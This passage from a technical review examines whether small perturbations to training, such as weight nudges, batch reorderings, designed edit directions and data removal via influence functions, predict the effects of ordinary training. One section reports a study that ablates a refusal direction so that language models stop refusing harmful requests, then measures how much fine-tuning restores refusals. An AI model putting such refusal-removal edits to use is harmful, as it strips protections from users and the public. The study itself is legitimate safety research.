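The jumps they report are also hard to interpret. In one case, the correct word's probability rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 in a single step, while their "logit gap" changed by only 0.009. They conclude that a smooth internal change produced a jump when the model converted logits into probabilities. But such a rise requires the word's log-odds to increase by about 2.9. The actual logits must have moved much further than this gap, which does not determine the probabilities because it ignores the lengths of the word vectors. When the researchers trained only small added matrices, the jumps disappeared in two models but persisted in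 all ten sentences in a third, and they could not explain why. Another jump came from how they selected tokens for the score. The study is a useful warning that a ranking can conceal steady progress, but it does not establish a threshold size in fine-tuning.

### Three sizes in language-model pre-training

Liu and colleagues tested the most extensive series of sizes in language-model training, using nudges and changes of batch order in 364 pairs of runs. They trained a small model with 76.8 million weights on web text, in steps of 131,072 tokens. They also trained OLMo-2 1B, an existing model with 1.485 billion weights, for another 2,000 steps.

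| Experiment | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Small model, ten checkpoints from one run | 118 |
| Small model, two more seeds | 16 |
| Small model, learning rate reduced by 20% | 8 |
| Small model, two other optimizers | 16 |
| Small model, training modified to reduce divergence | 150 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 56 |

The total overstates the independent evidence because most pairs come from different nudges at the same few checkpoints, and all the OLMo-2 pairs in the table come from one run.

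For the small model, the nudges were one part in a million, one part in 100,000 and one part in 10,000. After 200 steps, the distance between the two copies' updates was nearly the same at every size. The distance between their weights also changed little when the nudge was to the weights or $m$. When the nudge was to $v$, the distance between the weights rose from 0.113 to 0.171 and then to 0.818. These are increases of 1.5-fold and 4.8-fold, while a proportional response would have grown tenfold with each tenfold increase in the nudge. The researchers call the flat response saturation, and none of these series shows a linear range at 200 steps.

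The stronger growth for $v$ may result from how the researchers built the nudge, which may have been large for some weights despite its small overall size. They added random noise scaled to the overall length of $v$, which gives every entry noise of similar size. But the entries of $v$ are averages of squared gradients and usually differ by many orders of magnitude. An entry 100,000 times smaller than the typical one can therefore change by 100% under a nudge of "one part in 100,000". The researchers also set any entry that became negative to zero, and Adam takes unusually long steps when $v$ is close to zero.

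The flat response is clearest in a later experiment with the Muon optimizer on OLMo-2 1B. The table shows the relative distance between the two copies' weights 200 steps after a nudge to the weights.

| Size of nudge | From step 250 | From step 1,000 | From step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000229 | 0.000110 | 0.000025 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000208 | 0.000128 | 0.000023 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000238 | 0.000154 | 0.000102 |

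Making the nudge a hundred times larger barely changed the distance at step 250. It increased the distance at step 2,000, but probably because the nudge itself was still there. If training adds a separation of 0.000025 at right angles to a surviving nudge of 0.0001, the total distance is 0.000103, almost exactly the measured value. The same calculation gives 0.000149 at step 1,000, close to the measured 0.000154. The distance therefore seems to consist of the original nudge plus a separation that does not depend on the nudge's size.

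The size-independent part appeared quickly. Three steps after a nudge of one part in a million, the researchers' measure of the difference between the two copies' training states had grown between 24,000-fold and 72,000-fold. The copies' weights were at most about 0.0001 to 0.0002 apart even after 200 steps, so the early growth must have come mostly from the parts of the measure that compare their next updates.

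Rounding is one possible explanation. The program calculated gradients in bfloat16, so even a tiny difference between the copies could give them different rounding errors. The updates would then differ by an amount that depends on the number format instead of the nudge. A control with no nudge produced identical copies, which shows that the program was deterministic but does not rule out rounding as the cause. Repeating the series entirely in single precision would help separate rounding from saturation in the training itself.

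### Sensitive checkpoints and the learning rate

The size of the nudge had little effect, but the checkpoint mattered a lot. As the first section described, applying the same weight nudge in the small model's main run left updates 0.960 apart at step 2,000 but only 0.039 apart at step 4,000. At step 2,000, the nudge changed 35.7% of top predictions, and only one of 128 generated passages stayed identical.

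The corresponding figure for the 1B model was about 2% of top predictions, after both 200 and 1,000 steps. That figure is an average over several checkpoints and kinds of nudge, while 35.7% comes from the small model's most sensitive checkpoint. The larger model was also at a later stage of training, and its peak learning rate was 40 times lower. For these reasons, the difference does not show that larger models are more robust.

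Liu and colleagues proposed a score to identify sensitive checkpoints without running a continuation. The score measures how strongly Adam's update rule amplifies a random change to the weights over one to three steps, counting relative changes in the weights, the update and Adam's scaling. It was 1.116 at step 2,000 and 0.163 at step 4,000, which matches the order of the responses.

They then checked whether simpler quantities explained the same pattern, using all ten checkpoints in the main run.

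| Quantity at the checkpoint | Correlation with final update separation | Correlation with growth |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.984 | 0.872 |
| Length of the update | 0.979 | 0.892 |
| Proposed score | 0.640 | 0.731 |
| Length of the gradient | −0.229 | −0.177 |

The learning rate, which the experimenter knows without any calculation, predicted the response much better than the score did. Under the published schedule, it was about 0.0007 at step 2,000 and 0.00019 at step 4,000. This nearly fourfold difference could still produce the 25-fold difference in the response, because growth compounds over 200 steps.

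The score might still add information. After the researchers accounted for learning rate and update length, its correlation with growth was 0.692, but with ten checkpoints the p-value was 0.057. Adding the score to the simple quantities reduced the error in predicting growth by 14.5%, with a 95% interval from −3.3% to 30.7%.

A further test used 90 new pairs from three seeds and predicted each seed's responses from the other two. Adding the score slightly worsened predictions of early growth and weight separation, and slightly improved predictions of update separation and token disagreement. None of these differences was statistically reliable, and three seeds were too few for any of them to be.

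The most direct check compared checkpoints from different runs at the same step, with nearly equal learning rates and losses. Among ten such pairs, the checkpoint with the higher score had a median update separation only 0.003 larger, and its token disagreement was slightly smaller. The score therefore barely helped identify sensitive checkpoints when the learning rate was held fixed.

The results from other seeds fit this reading. In two runs, the score selected steps 1,500 and 2,000 as most sensitive, and the updates there ended about 0.96 apart. In the third, it selected step 3,500, when the learning rate was less than half as high, and the updates ended only 0.236 apart. If the third run resembled the others, an earlier checkpoint would have responded more strongly than the one the score selected.

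The researchers also trained with a learning rate 20% lower and found a separation of 0.783 at the high-scoring checkpoint and 0.160 at the low-scoring one. They infer that the effect does not depend on the speed of optimization. But the learning rate also declined during this run, so that decline could still explain the difference between the checkpoints. A better test would continue training from one checkpoint at several fixed learning rates, then from an early and a late checkpoint at the same rate.

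The 150 pairs with modified training show that damping the updates can reduce divergence. Damping at steps selected by the score reduced changed predictions at the sensitive checkpoint from 35.7% to 0.83% and raised the final loss by 0.11 nats. Selecting steps by gradient length reduced changed predictions to 0.76%, with almost the same final loss. Across all ten checkpoints, selecting by score gave 7% less update separation than selecting by gradient length. These results give little reason to prefer the score for choosing when to damp.

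### One-off nudges and changed batch order

Changing the batch order adds a new difference at every step, and it drove the copies' updates much further apart than a one-off nudge did. At every checkpoint, the updates were about as far apart as unrelated directions. The networks themselves may still have been similar, because even identical networks would make very different updates on different batches. The separation between updates is therefore a reasonable measure of divergence after a one-off nudge, when both copies train on the same batch, but a poor one after a change of data.

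Comparing predictions on a shared set of text is fairer. In the Muon experiment, switching to a different data stream at step 250 changed 13.3% of top predictions, compared with 8.7% at step 1,000 and 3.0% at step 2,000. Nudges to the weights or to Muon's memory changed between 1.1% and 1.6% at all three checkpoints. The effect of the nudges had levelled off well below that of switching data, so a flat response to nudges of different sizes did not show that the model had reached the greatest difference ordinary training could produce.

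A change of batch order has no obvious size to halve, but an experimenter could reorder one, ten or a hundred batches, then go back to training both copies of the network on the same sequence. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of reordered batches, a prediction made by adding up separate differences would be more credible.

### When a ranking survives but magnitudes do not

A first-order prediction can give the wrong magnitudes and still rank perturbations correctly. The ranking is correct whenever each perturbation's actual effect is the same increasing function of its predicted effect. For example, suppose three perturbations have predicted effects of 1, 2 and 3, and each response levels off as $1-e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the predicted effect. The actual effects are then 0.63, 0.86 and 0.95. The order is correct, although the largest effect is 1.5 times the smallest instead of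 three times.

The ranking of perturbations can reverse as their size changes if their response curves have different shapes. For a perturbation of size $e$, a response of $2e+50e^2$ is smaller than a response of $3e$ when $e$ is below 0.02 and larger when it is above. At $e=0.01$ the first response is 0.025 and the second is 0.03, while at $e=0.1$ they are 0.7 and 0.3. Near saturation, the gaps between effects may shrink below the noise, which makes the measured order partly random.

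Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, tested both ranking and magnitude, but they changed the internal state of a trained model instead of its training. Their recurrent network carries 192 numbers from step to step and predicts the motion of two objects. A change to those numbers, called a patch, makes the network continue as if an object had a different velocity. They moved the state forward and backward along 52 directions by a tenth of the patch's length, and compared the effects over the next eight steps with first-order predictions. The median rank correlation was at least 0.9994 in every group they tested.

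They tested magnitude at the full length of the patch. The median error of the first-order prediction ranged from 0.19 to 1.16 times the actual change, depending on the model and the situation. An error larger than the actual change is worse than predicting no change. The errors were larger when the patch altered whether the objects would collide, the kind of event that produces a threshold.

These results do not show that the predicted ranking held at the size where the magnitude predictions failed. The ranking test used perturbations ten times smaller and a different starting state, and it did not compare predicted with actual magnitudes. Some of the 52 directions came from the first-order calculation. If the 52 included both very strong and very weak directions, the ranking would have been easier to predict than if the perturbations had been similar in strength. A convincing test would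 compare ranks and magnitudes for the same perturbations at every size.

Experiments on a model's internal values are at best an analogy for training. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added small random changes of a fixed length to the vectors that represent a language model's prompt. As the model generated text, its internal states separated in sudden jumps but stayed within a limited region, which resembles thresholds followed by saturation. The weights never changed, and differences spread because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one. In training, differences spread through gradients, changed weights and the optimizer's memory, so the linear range has to be measured again.

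## Choosing directions and moments that ordinary training visits

Repeating a perturbation at several sizes shows how its effect grows along one direction. Ordinary updates move the weights in many other directions, where the effect and its linear range may differ. To support the claim that an effect carries over to ordinary updates, an experimenter has to choose directions and moments that resemble those of ordinary training, or at least measure how far they differ.

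### How little a random direction overlaps with an update

Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two changes $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine between two weight changes is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a network with $n$ weights, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0001 for 100 million weights.

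This makes a random control of matching size easy to beat. Suppose a small nudge along the gradient raises the loss by 0.01. A random nudge of the same length would typically change the loss by about 0.000001, up or down. A designed nudge of that length with a cosine of only 0.01 to the gradient would have about 100 times the effect of the random one, even though 99.99% of its squared length is perpendicular to the gradient. Beating the random control shows that the direction matters, but not that it resembles an ordinary update.

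Random directions also give a misleading picture of curvature. Suppose 100 of a network's 100 million directions have a curvature of 5 and the rest have almost none. The curvature along a random direction would be close to the average over all of them, which is 0.000005. With a learning rate of 0.1, a random nudge would hardly shrink from step to step, while a nudge along one of the 100 curved directions would halve at each step. Testing twenty random directions would not reveal this difference, because they would all have nearly the same curvature.

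The starting direction of a nudge can matter less over many training steps. If differences along one direction grow by 5% a step, a random nudge starts with about 0.0001 of its length in that direction, but after 189 steps this part is as long as the whole original nudge. The same growing difference may then dominate the effects of both a random nudge and a designed one.

Random nudges can also affect performance. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), a paper on linear structure in trained networks, starts from the premise that random search around pretrained weights seems to find directions that improve a task. The experimenter should therefore compare the random control with the twin run as well, rather than assume that its effect is zero.

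### Four sources of directions

| Direction | How to obtain it | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Draw a random number for each weight | Whether size alone explains an effect | Nearly perpendicular to any given update |
| Fresh-batch gradient | Compute the gradient on a new batch | The response to something like one extra training step | Leaves out the optimizer's memory and rescaling |
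| Designed direction | Derive it from a hypothesis | Whether that particular change has the effect | Training may never move the weights that way |
| Observed displacement | Subtract earlier weights from later ones | The response along the route that training took | Combines many causes |

With Adam, even the gradient on a fresh batch may point in a very different direction from the update. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, Adam moves both by about the learning rate, so the cosine between the gradient and the step is only 0.71. To imitate an ordinary update more closely, one can copy the full training state, let the optimizer take one step on the fresh batch and record how the weights change.

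An observed displacement includes whatever the optimizer did over $k$ steps:

$$D_k = \theta_{t+k}-\theta_t.$$

The experimenter can add 10%, 50% and 100% of $D_k$ to the weights at step $t$ and measure the quantity of interest each time. If the quantity changes in proportion to the fraction added, a first-order description works along that line. However, $D_k$ is a net displacement, so it leaves out movements that cancelled within the $k$ steps, and adding it to the weights does not reproduce the changes in the optimizer's state.

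To isolate the effect of a set of ordinary documents, the experimenter can train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, one with those documents and one with others in their place. The difference between the final weights is a direction that ordinary training produced because of those documents. Comparing it with the designed direction directly tests whether training moves the weights as the hypothesis assumes.

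### Batch gradients and random noise in an image classifier

In the most detailed of these experiments, Kwok and colleagues compared fresh-batch gradients with random noise. They mainly used ResNet-20, an image classifier with about a million weights, and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps using SGD. They compared each perturbed copy with its unperturbed twin, averaged the results over three runs and confirmed that unperturbed copies finished exactly the same.

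For the batch perturbation, they averaged the gradient over a fresh batch. For the Gaussian perturbation, they gave each weight random noise with variance $2/n_{\text{in}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to its layer. This matches the distribution of the starting weights, so no layer receives disproportionate noise. They then scaled both perturbations to the same length, a fraction $\sigma$ of the starting weights' length.

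The paper describes the batch perturbation as an extra training step, but its formula adds the gradient where SGD would subtract it, so taken literally, the perturbation moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss. This should matter little for small perturbations, because opposite perturbations leave the copies equally far apart within the linear range.

The main outcome was the loss barrier between the final weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

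$$B = \max_{\alpha}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha L(\theta)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big].$$

The researchers calculated the training loss at 11 evenly spaced points on the line between the two networks. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss.

At the very start of training, even tiny perturbations made the copies diverge, but the network withstood Gaussian perturbations somewhat better than batch ones. To go below a size of 0.01%, the researchers perturbed fewer weights instead of shrinking the noise further, which avoided numerical problems. Changing a single weight still produced a barrier, even though the change was much smaller than the noise from nondeterministic hardware.

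Sensitivity fell quickly: the same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when the researchers applied them 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. A falling learning rate cannot explain this early drop, because the rate was still rising during the 500-step warm-up. Less remaining training cannot explain it either, because 99.5% of the run was left. Both may contribute to the greater stability later in the run.

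The direction mattered more later in training, so an experimenter who compared random noise with batch gradients only at the start could have wrongly concluded that noise is a good substitute throughout.

The barriers could have appeared only because the two copies ordered their internal units differently. To test this, the researchers searched for the reordering that brought the two sets of weights closest together, but it did not lower the barriers. A better search might still find a reordering that does, but the same method can lower barriers between networks with different starting weights, and these copies started from the same weights. The copies' internal representations also differed more after earlier and larger perturbations, which reordering would not explain.

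The researchers checked whether a single nudge understates the effect of ordinary training noise. They scaled a batch nudge to the expected difference between two independent SGD steps, then compared it with training the copies on different noise from that point on. The continued noise produced higher barriers than the single nudge.

Other settings changed the sensitivity but did not remove it. A warm-up ten times longer lowered the barriers, as did a wider and shallower network. Using both lowered them further, but barriers remained after perturbations at the start. Adam made training less stable. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text reports that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, while the appendix reports the opposite for both. The large-batch runs also lasted only 10,000 steps, which complicates the comparison.

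### When the sensitive period ends

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, a larger image classifier. They applied a perturbation of 0.0000001 at various steps and compared the copies at later steps. In VGG-16, a substantial barrier appeared only if they perturbed the network before about step 2,500 and compared the copies after that step. An experimenter who perturbed at step 100 and stopped at step 2,000 would have missed the barrier.

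Zhou and colleagues also looked for a transition without perturbing anything, by tracking the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how a small training step on one image would change the network's output for another. In ResNet-20, the kernel changed rapidly until somewhere between steps 100 and 500, then kept changing within a much narrower range of directions. They infer that training passes from a chaotic phase to a stable one.

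In ResNet-20, Kwok and colleagues saw sensitivity fall by step 125, within the range that Zhou and colleagues found. The transition comes later in VGG-16, so the timing depends on the network, and an experimenter cannot take it from a study of a different one.

The evidence for a sharp boundary is weaker. Zhou and colleagues used one size of perturbation and did not compare kinds of direction. Kwok and colleagues tried several sizes and found that stability kept increasing throughout training, so the end of the sensitive period depends on the size of the perturbation. The size in the two-phase study is also ambiguous, because the notation for it normally means the number of weights changed. If it instead means the total length of a change spread over all of VGG-16's weights, rounding in single precision would erase much of the change.

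Later work on loss landscapes mostly supports the early drop in sensitivity. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes training copies of a deeper classifier, ResNet-110, on the same batches up to a chosen epoch and on different batches afterwards. The later the copies split, the lower the loss on the line between their weights. But for late splits, the curvature varied more along this line than the loss did, so two networks with no loss barrier between them can still respond differently to the same nudge.

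In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) offers a possible reason why copies split late in training stay connected. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. In image, speech and language models, copies with no barrier between them shared some of their strongest patterns, while copies with a barrier did not. Random perturbations during training destroyed both the shared patterns and the connection. This fits the idea that early training settles which patterns will dominate, but the perturbations could also have damaged the patterns and the connection independently.

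Early sensitivity has exceptions. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, reached the same minimum despite different training noise. If LeNet withstands even continued noise, Kwok and colleagues' claim that instability near the start of training is universal is too strong.

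Sensitivity can also depend more on the learning rate than on the stage of training. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports experiments on a three-layer network without batch noise. At moderate learning rates, the size of the final weights and the curvature at those weights varied smoothly with the rate. At higher rates, both varied erratically, and the outcome was sensitive to the starting weights.

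More training does not always make a network more stable when the task changes. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pre-training. On two of the five language tasks, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers. They saw a similar trend when fine-tuning OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. By contrast, copies of an image classifier pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from a late checkpoint had no measurable barrier with nudges of up to 1%. Increasing the nudge from 0.001% to 1% raised the final distance between the copies only from 39.4 to 40.4.

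The early drop in sensitivity is a reason to avoid evenly spaced checkpoints. With ten in a 25,000-step run, they would be 2,500 steps apart, and at most one would fall in the most sensitive period. Steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would cover that period better. The experimenter should use the same horizon at each checkpoint and record the learning rate, which closely tracked sensitivity in Liu and colleagues' language-model pre-training.

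### Measuring overlap with ordinary updates

The simplest way to measure overlap is to calculate the cosine between the designed change and each of many ordinary updates. The sign of each cosine matters because small overlaps can add up when they share a sign. If 10,000 updates of equal length each have a cosine of 0.01 with the designed change, together they move the weights 100 update lengths in its direction. If the cosines are the same size but their signs are random, the total movement along that direction is typically about one update length.

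An experimenter can also ask how much of the designed change $\delta$ lies within the space that $k$ updates span:

$$s = \frac{\|P\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2},$$

where $P$ projects a change onto that space. A random direction has an average $s$ of $k/n$. With 200 updates and 100 million weights, this is 0.000002. A designed change with an $s$ of 0.0002 would overlap 100 times more than chance, but 99.98% of its squared length would still lie outside anything those updates did. The experimenter therefore needs to report both the comparison with chance and the absolute share.

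*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* shows how differently the two can behave. The researchers edited five language models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and another shortened their answers. They then trained the edited models further, either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with rewards from a model that scores answers (reinforcement learning). About 0.1% of the example answers were refusals.

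To stop refusals, the researchers found a direction $d$ in the models' internal vectors that was linked to refusing. They then reduced or removed what the weight matrices $W$ wrote along it. For complete removal, the edit is

$$W_{\text{edited}} = W - d\,d^\top W.$$

Let $U$ be the change that later training made to the edited matrix. The researchers measured how much it affected the edited direction by

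$$u(d) = \frac{\|d^\top U\|}{\|d^\top W\|}.$$

This averaged 1.21%, compared with 0.55% for 1,000 random directions. The ratio, calculated for each run and then averaged, was 2.9. Training therefore changed the edited direction more than a typical one, relative to the original weights. Part of this difference could come from the denominator of $u$, because a direction along which the original weights wrote little would have a high $u$ even if the update was no larger along it than along other directions.

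A large $u$ does not mean that training undid the edit. For complete removal, the reversed fraction of the edit is

$$\text{rev} = u(d)\,\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between what the update writes along $d$ and what the original weights wrote there. In the six runs with complete removal, the cosine averaged 0.071. A $u$ of 1.21% and a cosine of 0.071 give a reversal of 0.09%, which matches the average over all 20 runs. The largest reversal was 0.79%.

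The small size of the update matters more than its poor alignment, which the paper emphasises. Even a perfectly aligned update of the same size would have reversed only 1.21% of the edit. The paper also states that about 93% of the update along $d$ points away from the axis that would undo the edit. That figure is one minus the cosine. The perpendicular part makes up 99.5% of the squared length.

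| Edit and later training | Effect of edit lost | $u(d)$ | Ratio to random directions | Edit reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, supervised | 69% | 2.13% | 2.52 | 0.27% |
| Refusal, reinforcement learning | 2% | 0.71% | 4.06 | 0.04% |
| Brevity, supervised | 27% | 1.35% | 1.65 | 0.04% |
| Brevity, reinforcement learning | −3% | 0.65% | 3.45 | 0.01% |

The overlap relative to chance was highest where the models kept almost all of the edit's effect on refusals, so it was a poor predictor of whether the behaviour would return. The absolute size of $u$ tracks the behaviour better in these four averages. But supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher and more than twice as many steps, so larger changes everywhere could explain both the size of $u$ and the change in behaviour.

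The average refusal rate was 90% before the edit, 6% after it, and 61% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers measured only the two kinds of matrix that they had edited in every model, so they could not trace how the behaviour returned. The lesson for carry-over claims is that a direction can control a behaviour without being the direction in which training changes it.

### Nudging along directions from real updates

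One way to avoid this problem is to take the directions from training itself. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, did this with small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Xu collected 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights and calculated the directions that accounted for most of the updates' combined squared length. The next step was to nudge the attention weights along each direction by 0.5% of the weights' length and record how much the model's internal vector changed for every pair of input numbers.

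For addition, the response rose and fell in a regular wave as the sum of the inputs increased. Xu measured the share of the variation at the strongest frequency, which would be 0.021 if all frequencies were equally strong. This share was 0.33, 0.16 and 0.40 for the three leading directions, all at nearly the same frequency, and 0.18 and 0.12 for the next two. The fourth direction had a higher share than the second, so this measure does not cleanly separate the leading directions from the rest.

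Multiplication showed a similar pattern after Xu reordered the numbers to suit its structure. For subtraction, the leading directions scored no higher than the others, and for the sum of two squares, no single frequency stood out. The regular pattern appeared in two of the four tasks, and all the models had only about 290,000 weights.

In the same study, random controls showed that affecting many of the same internal features was not special to the leading directions. Xu identified the 20 features that each leading direction affected most and measured the overlap between pairs of directions. The overlap score was between 0.25 and 0.60, where randomly chosen features would give about 0.02. But random directions in the weights gave average scores between 0.30 and 0.83. Pairs of artificial directions with the same angle between them led to the same conclusion.

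Xu measured the response immediately after each nudge, without training any further, so the results show which inputs are sensitive along directions that training used, but not how a nudge would affect later training. To test that, an experimenter would have to continue training both the nudged network and an identical copy that was not nudged.

### Whether the effects of two directions add

An ordinary update combines many directions, so separate nudges predict its effect only if their own effects add up. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* notes that several model-editing methods rely on a similar assumption when they add and subtract whole fine-tuning updates.

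Testing two directions $a$ and $b$ takes four continuations from the same checkpoint on the same batches: one without a nudge, one with each nudge alone and one with both. The interaction is

$$I = Q_{ab}-Q_a-Q_b+Q_0,$$

where $Q$ is the measured quantity in each run. If the effects add, $I$ is zero. Otherwise, for small nudges,

$$I \approx a^\top K\,b,$$

where $K$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the final $Q$ with respect to the weights at the time of the nudge.

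Suppose that $a$ alone raises the loss by 0.020, $b$ alone raises it by 0.030 and both together raise it by 0.065. The interaction is 0.015, or 30% of the sum of the separate effects. Halving both nudges should cut the interaction to about a quarter, 0.00375, and the sum of the separate effects to about half. Reversing $b$ should reverse the interaction's sign. If neither happens, the nudges may be too large for the approximation to hold, or the noise may be larger than the interaction. If each run has independent noise of standard deviation $s$, the interaction has a standard deviation of $2s$, so the test needs more repeats than a simple comparison with the twin.

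If one pair passes the test, that is weak evidence that the effects in a whole update add up. Suppose 100 directions each have an effect of 0.01, and every pair has an interaction of size 0.0001, or 1% of a single effect. The separate effects add up to 1. There are 4,950 pairs, so if their interactions are all positive, they add up to 0.495 and the total effect is about 50% larger than predicted. If the signs are random, the interactions mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.007 in size. Testing a few pairs may not distinguish these cases, so the experimenter should also apply all 100 nudges at once and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects.

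## Predicting what happens when training data are removed

A developer may want to know which documents caused an unwanted behavior in a model, or what the model would lose without one publisher's books. Retraining the model without each candidate set of documents would answer the question, but each answer would require a full training run. Researchers therefore use influence functions, which predict the result from a derivative. The derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, and researchers have long tested whether that effect carries over to removing the example completely.

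### From a tiny reweighting to removal

Suppose that training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The minimum shifts by some amount $\Delta$, and the slope at the new minimum is zero:

$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) \approx H\Delta + \epsilon g.$$

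Here $H$ is the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, and $g$ is the gradient of the example's loss at the same point. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is omitted because it is zero at the old minimum, and the approximation ignores terms of order $\epsilon^2$. Solving for the shift gives $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}g$.

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. If $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the loss on a test example, the predicted change in that loss is

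$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g.$$

A positive value means the model would do worse on the test example without $z$. *Leave-one-out retraining* checks this directly by training again without $z$ and measuring the actual change.

A model with one weight shows how accurate the formula is. The model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every example, its loss is half the squared error, and the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best $\theta$ is their mean, 4. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the value 10 is $4-10=-6$, so the formula predicts that removing this value moves $\theta$ by $-6/4=-1.5$, to 2.5. The mean of the remaining values is 2, so the true shift is $-2$ and the predicted shift is 25% too small. With $n$ training examples, the shortfall in this model is $1/n$ of the true shift, or 0.1% for 1,000 examples.

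The predicted loss can be much further off than the predicted weight. For a test value of 3, the loss is 0.5 both before and after the removal, because $\theta$ moves from one side of 3 to the other. The formula uses only the slope at $\theta=4$, which is 1, and predicts a change of −1.5, which would make the loss negative even though it cannot be.

### Close agreement in simple models

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) started the current interest in using influence functions, which come from statistics, for machine learning. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single minimum, on 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For one misclassified test digit, they found the 500 training digits with the largest predicted effects on it, then retrained 500 times, leaving out a different one of these digits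 each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. Conditions were ideal because training had reached the minimum and each removal changed only one example in 55,000.

Koh and Liang also tried a small image network with 2,616 weights. It had not fully converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping. For the 100 most influential training digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. They measured the actual changes by training for another 30,000 steps from the trained weights, which is a milder test than retraining from scratch.

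In another experiment, the researchers used a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. The predictions greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples, because the second derivative contains no information about how close an example is to the corner. When the researchers rounded the corner slightly in the influence calculation, the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose to 0.95, even though they had trained the classifier on the original loss.

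Larger networks require further approximations. A Hessian for a million weights has a trillion entries, so researchers estimate the product $H^{-1}g$ without forming the full matrix. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes two common methods. LiSSA builds up the estimate over many small steps, often thousands. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and combines two smaller matrices to approximate the layer's curvature.

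### Fragility in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether the agreement holds in larger networks. They started with a network for classifying iris flowers, small enough that they could calculate the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. In a separate series, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Because the Hessian was exact, the approximations in methods such as LiSSA cannot explain these low correlations.

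The experiment on image classifiers used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest predicted effects on it. For each of these 40 images, training continued from the finished weights without that image for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual effects.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
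|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

With 40 removals, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily arise by chance. On MNIST, the predictions were good for the two smallest networks and poor for the deeper ones. The pattern on CIFAR-10 is less clear, and the predictions for two of the deeper networks were better without weight decay. The word "fragile" is fair, because modest changes in the setup changed the correlation a lot. But the table does not support a rule that depth or missing weight decay always makes the predictions poor.

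Accuracy also depended on the choice of training examples. In the small MNIST network, predictions were much worse for training images around the 30th percentile of predicted influence than for the top 100. This is partly because the scores of the lower-ranked images hardly differ, so even small errors can change their order.

On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. Inaccurate retraining results may explain this as much as inaccurate predictions. When Basu and colleagues continued training with every photograph included, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could hide the effect of removing one photograph. A fall that was the same in every continuation would not affect a correlation, but the researchers also found that the retraining results varied widely. They suggest removing groups of examples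 instead.

### The question that the estimates answer

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the difference between the predicted and actual results of retraining into five parts.

1. The *warm-start gap* arises because retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from training that continues from the finished weights.
2. The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which keeps the predicted weights near the old ones.
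3. The *non-convergence gap* arises because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Further training then changes the network whether or not anyone removes an example.
4. The *linearization error* is the cost of replacing a curved response with a straight line.
5. The *solver error* comes from estimating $H^{-1}g$ approximately.

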